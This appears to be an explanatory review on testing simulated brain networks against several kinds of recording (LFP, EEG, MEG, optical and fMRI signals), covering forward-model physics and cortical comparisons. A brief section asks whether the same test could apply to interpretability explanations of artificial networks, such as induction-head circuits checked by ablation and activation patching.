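# Checking simulated brain networks against several measured signals, and whether the same test works for explanations of artificial neural networks

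## Background: what is simulated, what is measured and what is to be explained

Computational neuroscientists simulate networks of neurons to find out how brain tissue works. Interpretability researchers try to explain how artificial neural networks, such as those behind AI language models, arrive at their outputs. Both groups propose mechanisms for systems too complicated to understand by inspection, and both need a way to tell good proposals from bad ones. The natural first test is to compare outputs. The simulated neurons should fire as the recorded ones do, and the explanation of an artificial network should lead to the answers the network gives. But a wrong mechanism can also give the right outputs, so both fields need to decide what else a model should have to get right.

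The best-known example of a model that predicts well but explains little is the Ptolemaic model of astronomy, which placed the Earth at the centre of the universe and had the planets move along circles within circles, called epicycles. Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019) note in *The scientific case for brain simulations* that it predicted the orbits accurately and was used to make navigational charts for more than 1,500 years, but explained little about why planets move as they do. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), which asks whether large AI models will transform brain science, also uses the epicycles to argue that even perfect prediction does not amount to a mechanistic explanation. Isaac Newton's theory accounted for the orbits with two hypotheses, one about how masses attract each other and one about how forces accelerate them. It stood apart partly because the same two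 hypotheses also had to fit many other observations, including falling apples, cannon balls and the tides.

### Neurons and simulated networks

A neuron receives input at synapses, the contact points between cells. Many of these are on its dendrites, the branches that spread out from the cell body. When a synapse is active, ions flow across the cell's membrane and slightly change the voltage across it. If enough input arrives together, the voltage reaches a threshold and the neuron fires a spike, or action potential, a brief electrical pulse that travels along the cell's output fibre to its synapses on other neurons. The pulse measures tens of millivolts inside the cell. An electrode just outside picks up only tens to hundreds of microvolts, according to *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings*, and the whole event lasts about two milliseconds or less.

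The membrane currents also affect the voltage outside the cell. At an excitatory synapse, one that pushes the cell towards firing, positive ions flow into the cell at what physiologists call a current sink. The current must flow back out elsewhere along the membrane, at a source. Sinks and sources a fraction of a millimetre apart produce small voltages in the surrounding tissue, and most of the electrical recordings described below are based on these voltages.

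A spiking network simulation reproduces this process in time steps. At each step, the program updates each model neuron's voltage with the effect of incoming synaptic currents. If the voltage has crossed the threshold, the program sends a spike to all the neurons that receive input from that cell. In the simplest version, each cell is a point neuron, which has no spatial extent and a single voltage. A multicompartment neuron consists of many connected pieces that follow the cell's branching shape, each with its own voltage and ion channels, the pores that let current through. Some models leave out individual cells and use one unit to represent the average firing rate of a whole population.

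These choices greatly affect how much computing time a simulation needs. *EEG-fused Digital Twin Brain for Autonomous Driving in Virtual Scenarios* (2025) describes a whole-brain network of 10 million point neurons, each receiving about 100 connections on average, with the wiring between regions estimated from brain scans. Networks of multicompartment neurons are usually smaller. *Large-Scale Mechanistic Models of Brain Circuits with Biophysically and Morphologically Detailed Neurons*, a 2024 review by Dura-Bernal, Herrera and colleagues, includes a model of one area of the rat hippocampus with 450,000 such cells. According to the review, simulating one second of activity in models of this type takes hundreds to thousands of core hours (one core hour is one processor core working for an hour), but the main difficulty is missing data. Nobody has measured all the quantities that such a model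 needs, so modellers make educated guesses, for instance by borrowing values from a similar brain region or another species.

More detail does not automatically make a better model. Einevoll and colleagues note that point neurons reproduce very well the spikes recorded when experimenters inject current into a real cell. But a point neuron has no separation between current sinks and sources. Ness, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *On the validity of electric brain signal predictions*, explain that signals such as the EEG come from membrane currents spread out in space. Point-neuron simulations do not contain these currents, so modellers need an extra step to approximate the signals. A model can therefore reproduce spikes very well but be unable, without that extra step, to predict the other signals that laboratories measure.

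### What the instruments record

An electrode in brain tissue records a voltage with a fast and a slow part. The fast part contains spikes from nearby cells, typically less than 100 micrometres away (Hagen, Næss and colleagues, 2018, *Multimodal Modeling of Neural Network Activity*). The slow part is the local field potential (LFP), which reflects mainly synaptic currents and their return currents in cells up to a few hundred micrometres or some millimetres from the electrode. *Dichotomy between extracellular signatures of active dendritic chemical synapses and gap junctions* stresses that currents through voltage-gated channels in the dendrites also contribute heavily to the LFP, so "mainly synaptic" is a simplification. With a row of contacts running down through the layers of the cortex, experimenters can use the LFPs at neighbouring depths to estimate where current enters and leaves cells.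 The resulting map is called the current source density (CSD).

The same kind of activity can also be recorded farther from the neurons. Electrodes on the scalp record it as the EEG (electroencephalogram), and sensors outside the head record its magnetic field as the MEG (magnetoencephalogram). The ECoG is an intermediate method that uses electrodes laid on the surface of the cortex. Distance and the skull weaken the signal, and *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG* reports that the LFP is typically ten times larger than the EEG. The signal from a single synapse is far too weak to detect at the scalp. The EEG is detectable because many pyramidal cells, the large excitatory neurons of the cortex, lie side by side and receive input at the same time, so their contributions add up.

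Voltage-sensitive dye imaging and calcium imaging are optical methods. In the first, a dye in the cell membranes changes its fluorescence with the membrane voltage, and a camera above the cortex records the summed light from many overlapping cells. Newton, Reimann and colleagues (2021) computed what such a camera would record from a simulated network of about 31,000 neurons in *In silico voltage-sensitive dye imaging reveals the emergent dynamics of cortical populations*. In the simulation, more than 90% of the light came from the top half-millimetre of tissue, and individual spikes were not visible in the signal. Calcium imaging uses an indicator that lights up when calcium enters a cell, as happens after a spike, so it follows firing more than synaptic input. *Precise calcium-to-spike inference using biophysical generative models* lists delays and nonlinearities in both the calcium and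 the indicator, which make the signal a slow and distorted record of firing.

Each of these quantities is an observable, meaning that it can be measured on the system and compared with a model's prediction. Not all of them are independent. Ness and colleagues expect the LFP, ECoG, EEG and MEG to share one origin, the membrane currents that follow synaptic input to large groups of aligned pyramidal cells. *Studying Synaptically Evoked Cortical Responses ex vivo* reports wide agreement that synaptic potentials also dominate population voltage imaging. A model that matches four of these signals has therefore probably not passed four separate tests. Spikes and calcium signals add a different kind of information because they depend on the cells' output.

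Comparing a simulation with a recording requires a forward model, which is a calculation that predicts what a given instrument would record from the simulated network's activity. The whole-brain network of 10 million neurons has a simple forward model for the EEG, which treats each small block of cortex as a current source whose strength is the sum of the synaptic currents in it. Working out the activity from a recording is called the inverse problem, and it often has many solutions. A forward model lets the modeller avoid this problem by proposing a mechanism, computing the signal it would produce and comparing that signal with the recording.

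### The case for predicting every signal

Until about 2018, as Hagen and colleagues observed, models of cortical networks had typically predicted only spikes, so most of the available recordings could not be used to test them. Building on this observation, Einevoll and colleagues proposed a research programme in which brain simulations predict spikes, the LFP, the EEG, the MEG and optical signals, all computed from the same underlying activity. They compare this to weather simulation, which has to predict the temperature, rain and wind at particular places. They consider the physics of these measurements well enough established to make such predictions. They make an exception for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, because in 2019 no one had established how the activity of individual neurons gives rise to that signal.

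Einevoll and colleagues' argument depends largely on distinguishing three terms. The *model* is the set of equations with every parameter filled in, the *simulator* is the software that can run it, and a *simulation* is one such run. They compare simulators to calculus. Newton needed calculus to work out what orbits his hypotheses implied, but calculus wasn't one of the hypotheses, and if the orbits had come out wrong he could have used the same calculus on a different force law. Einevoll and colleagues want to use simulators in the same way. Each fully specified model is then a hypothesis about how a piece of brain is built, and a bad fit counts against the model rather than the simulator. The separation is a little less clean than the analogy suggests, because a simulator builds in the accepted biophysics of single neurons and a forward model makes assumptions about tissue and instruments.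 A mismatch with the recordings could in principle come from either. All ten authors worked in the Human Brain Project, the European programme that was developing such simulators, and the paper also calls for long-term funding of them.

The contest between models is based on the "biological imitation game", which Christof Koch and Michael Buice proposed in *Cell* in 2015. They were responding to the Blue Brain Project's reconstruction of a slice of rat cortex, with about 30,000 neurons and 40 million synapses. Koch and Buice adapted Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by its answers. In their version, the judge gets the response to some input and has to say whether it came from the simulation or from living tissue. Bownds (2015), in *Hoopla over a bit of rat brain…a complete brain simulation?*, reproduces the passage where they conclude that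 a modeller should add a mechanism only if a trained observer can assess its effect on a specific set of measurables. If real and simulated tissue have indistinguishable firing rates, finer molecular detail would seem irrelevant to explaining the electrical activity.

The verdict therefore depends on which measurables are in the set. Koch and Buice ask whether one could remove the active channels in the dendrites without any noticeable effect. Perhaps one could if only firing rates are compared, but the answer may well differ for the LFP, given how much those channels contribute to it. This seems to be the best reason for using several kinds of signal, since each new kind can reveal a simplification that the others do not. Bownds called the reconstruction a waste of money because real wiring keeps changing, while the simulated wiring was fixed. His objection also concerns the choice of measurables,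 since comparing short recordings does not test whether a model can learn.

Einevoll and colleagues expect whole classes of models, with similar structures and parameters, to do about equally well, rather than a single model to win. They also expect the leading class to shrink as more experiments come in. When many different mechanisms or parameter settings produce the same measured result, this is called degeneracy. The opposite ideal is identifiability, where only one explanation satisfies the chosen tests. It is reasonable to expect the class to shrink, but the remaining models may not share a mechanism. How well a signal narrows the class depends largely on whether rival models make different predictions about it. One of the paper's sample questions is whether the EEG over the visual cortex can distinguish two candidate models of that area. If both predict the same EEG, recording it does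 not help to choose between them.

They also acknowledge that the criteria for judging a brain model are unsettled. Newton knew that he had to match orbits, but it is unclear whether a brain model should reproduce the exact timing of each cell's spikes or only the average rate of a population. It is also unclear whether the model should match the full time course of the LFP or just its power at each frequency. They argue that testing can begin anyway and that the criteria may change along the way. That is reasonable for a young field, but a modeller who picks the measure of fit after seeing the results can get a good fit much more easily.

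### Artificial networks and their explanations

The units of an artificial neural network have little in common with the cells described so far. A unit typically multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function and passes on a number, its activation. Units have no membrane currents, and those in language models do not produce spikes. A researcher with access to the network can read every weight and activation exactly and still not understand what they accomplish together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes behavioural study, which looks only at inputs and outputs, from mechanistic study, which examines the computations in between. Mechanistic study usually produces a circuit, a part of the network that is said to carry out a particular behaviour.

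The survey's running example, which is small enough to follow in full, is how a language model continues a repeated sequence. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. After the sequence A B C A B, a good guess is C, because C followed B the last time. In a small two-layer network, researchers traced this guess to two attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. The first head copies the identity of each token into the next position, so the position of C also records that B came before it. The second, called the induction head, matches the current token, B, against this copied information, finds the position of C and raises the score of C as the next token.

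Researchers can test such an explanation with two kinds of intervention, ablation and activation patching. Ablation removes a component's activation, for instance by setting it to zero. If ablating the induction head ruins the prediction, the head mattered. Activation patching replaces the activation with the one from another input. Suppose the other input is A D C A B. A researcher takes what the first head wrote at the position of C in that input and inserts it into the original run. The mark is now "preceded by D", which doesn't match B, so the score of C should drop. In both cases the researcher measures the effect at the output, usually as the change in the score of the right answer.

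A rival explanation is that the network repeats the token from three places earlier. On A B C A B this also gives C, so the output on that input cannot distinguish the two explanations. The patch can, because the rival explanation does not involve the mark and so predicts no drop. Changing the input to A B C D A B would also distinguish them, because the rival then predicts D.

An intervention can rule out some accounts of what a component does, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that its effect may still fit several others. The paper gives an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing one song region in a zebra finch impairs the bird's singing at once, yet singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream. Artificial networks show a related effect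 in the opposite direction, because later components partly compensate for an ablated attention head. In both cases, the change in output reflects both the component and how the rest of the network reacts to the intervention.

### The proposed comparison

An explanation of an artificial network plays the same role as a candidate brain model. A circuit that preserves the network's outputs is rather like a simulated cortex that reproduces the spikes but has never been tested against the local field potential (LFP). Einevoll and colleagues propose fixing this in neuroscience by testing models against more kinds of measurement. The equivalent in interpretability would be to require an explanation to predict several measurements of the network's interior as well as its outputs. One reason to try this is Hu and colleagues' argument that the two fields face the same problem of inference, and that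 interpretability has been repeating steps neuroscience went through earlier.

The comparison assumes, though, that interpretability researchers check their explanations only against input-output behaviour, which is doubtful as a general claim. Barez and colleagues recommend evaluating a method on five dimensions. Many of the scores they list do measure a change in the output, but others measure how closely a reconstruction matches the network's internal activations, or whether the same components reappear under a different random seed. How far the assumption holds depends on what interpretability studies actually measure.

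The analogy could also fail because researchers have more direct access to artificial networks than to brains. Neuroscientists need forward models because their instruments blend the activity of thousands of cells into one trace, but researchers can read an artificial network's activations directly. It is therefore unclear what a second or third kind of signal would be, or whether it could rule out anything that the activations and a well-chosen patching experiment had not already ruled out.

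## How simulated currents become electric, magnetic and optical signals

For an electrode in brain tissue, a forward model has two steps. First, the simulator calculates how much current crosses the membrane in each piece of each model neuron. Then a formula from physics gives the voltage that all these currents together produce at the electrode. EEG and MEG need extra calculations because their sensors are outside the head. Optical signals need a different calculation, and for fMRI part of the calculation is still uncertain.

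### From membrane currents to a voltage

When two neighbouring compartments of a model neuron have different voltages, current flows between them inside the dendrite, and Ohm's law gives the size of this current. Suppose 3 nanoamperes (nA) flow into a compartment from one neighbour and only 2 nA flow on to the next. The remaining 1 nA leaves through the membrane, so this compartment is a current source of 1 nA.

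For the second step, imagine that a current *I* enters the tissue at a single point and spreads out equally in all directions. At a distance *r* it passes through a sphere with an area of 4π*r*², so the current per unit of area is *I*/(4π*r*²). Dividing this by the tissue's conductivity σ, a measure of how easily current flows through it, gives the electric field. Adding up the field from far away to the distance *r* gives the potential:

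φ = *I* / (4πσ*r*)

The effects of several currents simply add up, so an electrode near many compartments records

φ = *I*₁/(4πσ*r*₁) + *I*₂/(4πσ*r*₂) + *I*₃/(4πσ*r*₃) + …

Each *r* is the distance from one current to the electrode. Sources count as positive and sinks as negative. *Computing extracellular electric potentials from neuronal simulations* (Ness, Halnes and colleagues, 2020) derives this sum from more general equations for how ions move in the fluid between cells.

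For example, a cell might have a 1 nA sink and a 1 nA source 200 micrometres apart, in tissue with a conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre. The electrode is 50 micrometres from the sink, at right angles to the line between sink and source. The sink contributes about −5.3 microvolts. The source is about 206 micrometres from the electrode (by Pythagoras' theorem) and contributes about +1.3 microvolts, so the electrode records about −4.0 microvolts. If the sink and source swap places, it records about +4.0 microvolts. An electrode at equal distances from both records nothing, although the same currents are flowing.

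The change of sign makes recordings harder to interpret. An excitatory synapse on the upper dendrites produces a sink there and a source near the cell body. An inhibitory synapse near the cell body produces much the same pattern, with a source there and a sink higher up. According to Ness and colleagues, such cases are hard to tell apart in the LFP.

The formula also shows why a point neuron produces no field. All the current that enters a cell must leave it again, counting the current that charges the membrane. In a point neuron it enters and leaves at the same place, so every term in the sum has the same distance *r* and the terms cancel, however much input the neuron receives and however often it fires. A model cell needs at least two compartments, like the sink and source in the example, to produce a field.

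Thousands of cells contribute to a real LFP, and their contributions can cancel too. Ness and colleagues simulated 10,000 pyramidal cells that received three waves of excitatory input. The first wave reached the lower dendrites and produced a negative LFP there and a positive one near the top. The second reached the upper dendrites and produced the opposite pattern. The third reached all depths evenly, and most of the LFP cancelled, though spikes still appeared in the fast part of the voltage. A weak LFP can therefore accompany strong input, which is one reason to record both the LFP and the fast part of the voltage.

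LFPy, a Python package for these calculations, runs on top of NEURON, a widely used simulator of multicompartment cells. In 2018, Hagen and colleagues extended it from single cells to whole networks and added the calculation of EEG and MEG signals. LFPy can spread each compartment's current along a line instead of placing it at a point, and it can average the voltage over the surface of an electrode. It also sets a minimum distance between current and electrode, because the formula gives an infinite voltage at zero distance. The calculated voltages outside the cells do not affect the simulated cells. This is usually a reasonable simplification, because the 4 microvolts in the example are more than ten thousand times smaller than the roughly 70 millivolts across a resting neuron's membrane.

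### From the cortex to the scalp

Far from a cell, the exact position of each current hardly matters, and a single quantity can stand in for all of them. This is the current dipole moment, **p**, which is the sum of every membrane current multiplied by its position. For one sink and one source it is the current times the distance between them, pointing from sink to source. The example cell has a dipole moment of 1 nA times 200 micrometres. At a distance *R* from the cell, the potential is approximately

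φ ≈ *p* cos θ / (4πσ*R*²)

where θ is the angle between the dipole's direction and the line to the electrode. The potential of a dipole falls with the square of the distance, faster than that of a single current, because sink and source increasingly cancel.

In the example, at 1 millimetre from the cell's centre, in line with the sink and source, the approximation gives 53.1 nanovolts and the full sum gives 53.6. At 200 micrometres, the approximation is 25% too low. *Biophysical modeling of the neural origin of EEG and MEG signals* (Næss, Halnes and colleagues, 2020) reduced detailed simulations to single dipoles and found that this gave accurate EEG signals but was less suitable for the ECoG, whose electrodes are very close to the upper dendrites. LFPy avoids this problem by using many short dipoles for each cell, one for every current that flows between neighbouring compartments, and adding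 up their effects.

EEG electrodes are about 10 millimetres from the neurons. At that distance, the example cell would produce about half a nanovolt in uniform tissue. Reaching 10 microvolts would take about 19,000 such cells, all lined up and active at the same moment, and the skull would weaken the signal further.

The four-sphere head model represents the brain, the fluid around it, the skull and the scalp as concentric shells. Næss and colleagues give the shells outer radii of 7.9, 8.0, 8.5 and 9.0 centimetres. In their version, the fluid conducts five times as well as the brain, and the skull a twentieth as well. These differences in conductivity blur and weaken the pattern on the scalp but do not noticeably filter out particular frequencies.

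More realistic models use the anatomy of real heads. The New York Head, for example, combines MRI scans of 152 adults. Its developers calculated the electric field that current passed through scalp electrodes would produce in the brain. By the reciprocity theorem, this field also gives the voltage that a dipole anywhere in the brain would produce at those electrodes. The results form a table called the lead field. Modellers multiply it by a dipole moment to get the EEG, and can reuse the table for any simulated activity.

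For the MEG, the same dipole moment goes into a different formula:

**B** = (μ₀/4π) **p** × **R** / *R*³

Here **B** is the magnetic field, μ₀ is the magnetic constant, **R** is the vector from the dipole to the sensor, and × is the cross product. The head's magnetic properties are almost the same as those of empty space, so Hagen and colleagues could use this formula for any head model made of concentric spheres without modelling how the skull affects the field. The cross product is zero along the dipole's direction and largest at right angles to it. In uniform tissue, the electric potential is instead largest along the dipole's direction and zero at right angles to it. EEG and MEG can therefore provide different information about the same currents, but an error in the model's dipole will affect both predicted signals.

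Næss and colleagues point out that researchers understand fairly well how dipoles produce signals at the scalp, but know much less about which kinds of neural activity produce the dipoles. Even for familiar EEG rhythms such as alpha waves, the underlying activity remains unclear. Simulated networks can provide testable candidate explanations of that activity, which a better head model cannot.

### From voltage and calcium to light

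Optical signals need different forward models because they do not come from the potential outside the cells. For voltage-sensitive dye imaging, the modeller starts with the membrane voltage in each compartment. The dye is in the membrane, so a compartment with more membrane gives off more light, and the signal is roughly an average of the voltages weighted by membrane area. The modeller also has to estimate how much dye reaches each depth and how much light from there returns to the camera. Both are greater near the surface, which helps to explain why nearly all the light in Newton and colleagues' simulated images came from the top half-millimetre.

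To simulate calcium imaging, the modeller must calculate how calcium builds up and clears after each spike and how much of it binds to the indicator. A point-neuron simulation already provides the spikes, so it can produce an approximate calcium signal much more easily than an LFP. The calculation is weakest on the chemistry, because the speed of each step and the level at which the indicator saturates vary with the indicator and the cell.

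### Does fMRI have a forward model yet?

The gap between the activity of individual neurons and the usual fMRI signal, called BOLD (blood-oxygen-level-dependent), led Einevoll and colleagues to make an exception for fMRI in 2019. The gap has since narrowed but still exists.

Researchers have long used a simplified description called the Balloon model, and *Robust and Sparse Group Dynamic Causal Modeling via Student-t Parametric Empirical Bayes* (2026) still uses a version of it. In this version, activity in a brain region raises a signal that widens blood vessels, so more blood flows in. The veins swell, and the amount of haemoglobin without oxygen changes. The model calculates BOLD from that amount and the volume of the veins. It uses one set of equations for a whole region and does not represent individual neurons or vessels.

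In *Biophysical simulations of fMRI responses using realistic microvascular models*, Hartung, Berman and colleagues (2026) replaced this description with a physical model of the vessels. Their artificial network for a piece of human cortex has 137,500 vessel segments. They calculated how blood flows through it, how oxygen passes into the tissue, and how the remaining haemoglobin disturbs the scanner's magnetic field. For each simulation they adjusted only two quantities, to match normal blood flow and oxygen use at rest. This is close to what Einevoll and colleagues had asked for, but it starts with the arteries instead of the neurons, using recordings of how arteries in mice and rats widen when an experimenter stimulates a forepaw.

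Nobody can make such recordings non-invasively in people, so Hartung and colleagues extended the rodent data to the thicker human cortex in four different ways. The simulated BOLD signal peaked at 4.5 and 5 seconds with the first two and at about 7 and 7.5 seconds with the others. Only the last two resembled human fMRI, and the team used the simpler of them to compare the species. The finding that human responses peak about two seconds later than mouse responses therefore depends partly on this choice, not only on the physics of blood flow.

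Other models try to describe how neurons affect arteries. Tesler, Linne and Destexhe (2023), in *Modeling the relationship between neuronal activity and the BOLD signal*, start with equations for the average firing in a network of 10,000 spiking neurons. In their model, excitatory synapses release glutamate, which raises calcium in support cells called astrocytes. The astrocytes release a substance that widens small arteries, and the Balloon model turns the extra blood flow into BOLD. Tesler and colleagues write that the mechanism is still under discussion, and they leave out other possible routes, such as nitric oxide from inhibitory neurons. *A quantitative model for human neurovascular coupling with translated mechanisms from animals* includes separate pathways for pyramidal cells and inhibitory interneurons, but fits them to data from five animal and human studies instead of deriving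 them from physics.

Some network simulators can produce a BOLD curve, as *BOLD Monitoring in the Neural Simulator ANNarchy* describes, but this does not settle how neurons control blood vessels. If the curve fails to match a recording, the fault could easily lie in how the simulator models that control rather than in the simulated network. For now, fMRI seems a much weaker test of a network model than the LFP or EEG.

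### Getting signals out of point-neuron networks

A modeller who wants an LFP from a point-neuron network has to add the missing geometry. The simplest shortcut is to assume the LFP is proportional to the firing rate, but this leaves out how synapses and dendrites shape the signal over time. Three more careful methods differ in how much geometry they add.

In *Hybrid scheme for modeling local field potentials from point-neuron networks*, Hagen, Dahmen and colleagues (2015) simulated a network of about 78,000 point neurons, representing one square millimetre of visual cortex, and saved all the spikes. They then gave each point neuron a detailed counterpart with realistic dendrites and replayed the spikes as synaptic input to these cells. The detailed cells had no connections with each other and only converted the input into membrane currents, which were then summed in the usual way.

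Because of this separation, a computer can process each detailed cell independently, which makes the work easy to divide among many processors. A modeller can also change the cells' shapes and see how the LFP changes while the spikes stay the same. But the spikes and the LFP come from different models of the same cells. A detailed cell might have fired at different times than its point counterpart did, and the scheme cannot correct for that.

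It also needs much more information than the original simulation. The modeller has to supply the shape and position of every cell and the location of each synapse on the dendrites. Hagen and colleagues found that correlations in the synaptic input make the LFP depend on the density of neurons in a complicated way. A correct prediction therefore needs a realistic density, and it isn't safe to simulate fewer cells and scale up the result.

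**Weighted sums of synaptic currents.** A point-neuron simulation does record the total synaptic current into each cell, and Mazzoni, Lindén and colleagues (2015), in *Computing the Local Field Potential (LFP) from Integrate-and-Fire Network Models*, looked for a way to estimate the LFP directly from quantities like this one. They simulated 4,000 excitatory and 1,000 inhibitory point neurons and calculated a reference LFP by feeding the same synaptic input into detailed cells. Then they compared it with several stand-ins, or proxies, including the average firing rate, the average membrane voltage and various sums of currents. The best general formula was

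LFP(*t*) ∝ *E*(*t* − 6 ms) − 1.65 *I*(*t*)

where *E* and *I* are the total excitatory and inhibitory currents into the pyramidal cells. The excitatory current enters with a delay of 6 milliseconds, and the inhibitory current has 1.65 times the weight. The two currents have opposite signs, so subtracting one from the other makes their effects add up. This fits the geometry of the reference cells. They had inhibitory synapses only in the lower part, while excitatory synapses also covered the upper dendrites, and as described above, inhibition low down and excitation high up produce similar fields.

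The formula accounted for most of the reference LFP's variation over time at every recording position, and it still worked well when Mazzoni and colleagues changed the cells' shapes considerably. It also takes very little computation. But it was designed for tissue in which a single population of pyramidal cells dominates the LFP. Hagen and colleagues object that the cortex usually has several contributing populations at different depths, whose positive and negative fields partly cancel in a way that one fixed sum of currents cannot capture.

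**Kernels.** The third method starts from the sending neuron. When a neuron fires, it activates synapses on hundreds of other cells, which together produce a brief voltage at the electrode, called the neuron's kernel. To calculate the neuron's contribution to the LFP, the modeller places a copy of the kernel at the time of each spike and adds up the copies, which is called convolution. Summing the contributions of all neurons gives the whole LFP, as long as each neuron's spikes always have the same effect and the effects add.

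The usual shortcut is to average the kernels of all the neurons in a population and convolve this average with the population's firing rate. This is very fast and works even with models that contain only firing rates. However, averaging loses some accuracy, and how much has to be checked.

### When the average kernel is good enough

For example, suppose a population has two neurons, and a spike from the first produces 1 microvolt while a spike from the second produces 3 microvolts. The average kernel is 2 microvolts. If only the first neuron fires, the method predicts 2 microvolts instead of 1. If both fire together, it correctly predicts 4 microvolts. The error therefore depends on how much the kernels differ and how often the neurons fire separately.

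Ness and colleagues worked this out for populations of any size in their 2025 paper. The expected squared error is

⟨*E*²⟩ = (*N* − 1) ∫ (*A*ₖ − *C*ₖ)(*A*ₛ − *C*ₛ) dτ

where *N* is the number of sending neurons. *A*ₖ measures how well a neuron's kernel matches a copy of itself shifted by a time τ, and *C*ₖ how well it matches another neuron's kernel after the same shift. *A*ₛ and *C*ₛ compare fluctuations in the spike trains in the same way. If all the kernels are identical, the first bracket is zero. If all the neurons fire at exactly the same times, the second bracket is zero. In either case the error disappears.

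Complete synchrony is unrealistic, so the results for weak correlations are more useful. In the simulations, weak correlations barely changed the absolute error but made the LFP much larger, so the error fell as a share of the signal. Adding neurons reduced this relative error only when there was some correlation.

To see how much real kernels might differ, Ness and colleagues used a detailed model of a rat pyramidal cell. By default, each sending neuron had synapses on 500 such cells, with strengths, delays and positions that varied randomly. When the synapses were concentrated on the lower or upper dendrites, the kernels had similar shapes and the average worked well. When the synapses covered the whole cell evenly, the kernels varied more and largely cancelled, and the relative error was high at every depth. More target cells per neuron made the kernels more alike and reduced the error.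 Errors were also lower for the EEG, because kernels are more alike when measured from far away.

In these results, the method's relative error is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the signal. The relative error is largest for connections that contribute little to the LFP, so it may not matter much in the total. This makes the method attractive for large cortical simulations, especially of activity such as epileptic seizures, in which many neurons fire together. It may work less well in regions without pyramidal cells, such as the basal ganglia.

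The analysis measures only the error that averaging introduces. It can't show whether the kernels themselves were right, because its reference signal also comes from kernels, one for each neuron, in cells whose responses simply add up. An earlier study from 2022, which Ness and colleagues review, offers some reassurance about the kernels. It compared the kernel method with a fully detailed network and found the method quite accurate in most cases.

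Measuring kernels in real tissue instead of simulating them would avoid some assumptions, but a measured kernel may not isolate one neuron's effect. Experimenters usually average the LFP around the spikes of one neuron, and if other neurons tend to fire at about the same time, the average includes their effects too. Some kernels measured this way begin before the spike that supposedly caused them, so they cannot be purely the effect of that spike.

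### What physics fixes and what modellers assume

The laws of physics determine both the electric potential and the magnetic field from the membrane currents and the tissue's conductivity. This is an important strength of forward models, because a modeller cannot adjust those laws to improve the fit with a recording.

The simple formula assumes that conductivity is the same everywhere in brain tissue and in every direction, which is not accurate. In one part of the rat cortex, current flows up to 50% more easily along the depth of the cortex than sideways, and in the hippocampus the conductivity differs between layers. Ness and colleagues judge that the uniform version still gives fairly good estimates in the cortex, and modellers can use more complicated versions where it does not. If only the overall conductivity is wrong, the error changes only the size of the signal. In the example, raising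 the conductivity by half would shrink the signal from −4.0 to about −2.7 microvolts without changing its time course.

Other simplifications fail only in particular conditions. The formula leaves out voltages caused by ions spreading from high to low concentration. These voltages change slowly, and most recording equipment filters them out, but they matter in conditions such as spreading depression, a wave of disturbed activity in which ion concentrations change greatly. A large electrode can also affect the measurement because it blocks current. It can almost double the signal from a nearby cell in front of it, or almost halve the signal from one behind it.

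Assumptions about the cells are harder to check and can matter more. Moving synapses from the lower to the upper dendrites can reverse the sign of the LFP, and spreading them out can almost eliminate the signal. Hagen and colleagues noted in 2015 that detailed data on synapse positions were scarce because collecting them takes so much experimental work. They had to combine general connection statistics with a limited set of reconstructed cell shapes for their own model.

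In the hybrid scheme, the positions of the synapses on the detailed cells don't affect the spikes, so a modeller could move them until the LFP matches a recording without changing the network. The match would then be little evidence that the network is right. The forward model would be more like a fitted alignment map in interpretability, which is a rule, adjusted to the network being studied, for matching its activations to the variables of an explanation. Modellers can avoid this by taking the positions from anatomical data before looking at the LFP. In a fully detailed network, such as the model of mouse visual cortex that researchers have compared with recordings, moving a synapse can also change when the cell fires, so the spikes provide at least some check on where the synapses go.

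## Simulated cortex compared with recordings

In *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations*, Rimehaug, Stasik and colleagues (2023) provide evidence on how well spikes can check the positions of synapses. They compared an existing model of the mouse's primary visual cortex with recorded spikes and LFPs, and changed it until it fitted both. An intermediate version fitted the firing rates but did not fit the LFPs.

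### The recordings and the model

The recordings came from a public survey by the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, which placed six thin probes in the brain of each of 58 mice. Each probe picked up spikes and LFPs at closely spaced depths. Rimehaug and colleagues used the responses to one simple stimulus, a grey screen that turned white for a quarter of a second. Every mouse saw the flash 75 times. Five mice had no readable LFP from the visual cortex during the flashes, and nobody could recover the exact probe position for nine others. That left 44 mice for the CSD analysis.

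The cortex has six layers, numbered from the surface down. In most of the mice, a brief sink appeared in layer 4 about 40 milliseconds after the flash began. A longer sink followed in layers 5 and 6 at about 50 milliseconds. At about 60 milliseconds, another long sink appeared in layers 1 to 3, with a source below it around layer 4. To get a single target for the model, the team used principal component analysis, which finds the pattern that accounts for the most variation in the data. This pattern accounted for only 50.4% of the variance across the 44 mice. Using the plain average as the target led to the same conclusions.

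The model has 230,924 neurons. A central cylinder of cortex, 0.8 millimetres across, contains 51,978 multicompartment neurons, and a surrounding ring contains 178,946 point neurons. Only the central cells can produce a field. They have active ion channels in the cell body but passive dendrites. The model's developers had positioned the synapses using rules from the anatomical literature. Rimehaug and colleagues drove the model with spikes recorded during the same flashes in the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes. The model's own artificial thalamic input had made the cortex respond 20 to 30 milliseconds too late.

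### Two measures of fit

To compare CSD patterns, the team used the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. One can think of the sinks in a pattern as earth piled on a map whose axes are depth and time. The distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into another, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves:

W(P₁, P₂) = min over γ of ∫∫ *c*(*x*, *y*) γ(*x*, *y*) d*x* d*y*

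Here γ is a plan for how much earth to move from each point *x* to each point *y*, and *c* is the penalty for moving one unit between them. If the model's sink has the right depth but comes 10 milliseconds late, all the earth must move 10 milliseconds. If only a quarter of the sink is that late, the distance is a quarter as large. A point-by-point comparison would be less useful, because a sink that misses the real one by a little could score as badly as one that misses it by a lot. The team calculated the distance separately for sinks and sources and added the two.

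The measure ignores the size of the currents. Before comparing two patterns, Rimehaug and colleagues scaled each so that its sinks added up to −1 and its sources to +1. A model with currents ten times too large could therefore get a perfect score. The relative weight given to errors in depth and in time is also somewhat arbitrary. It depends on the spacing of the grid, which had 30 depths and 100 time points, and they acknowledge that it need not have a physiological basis.

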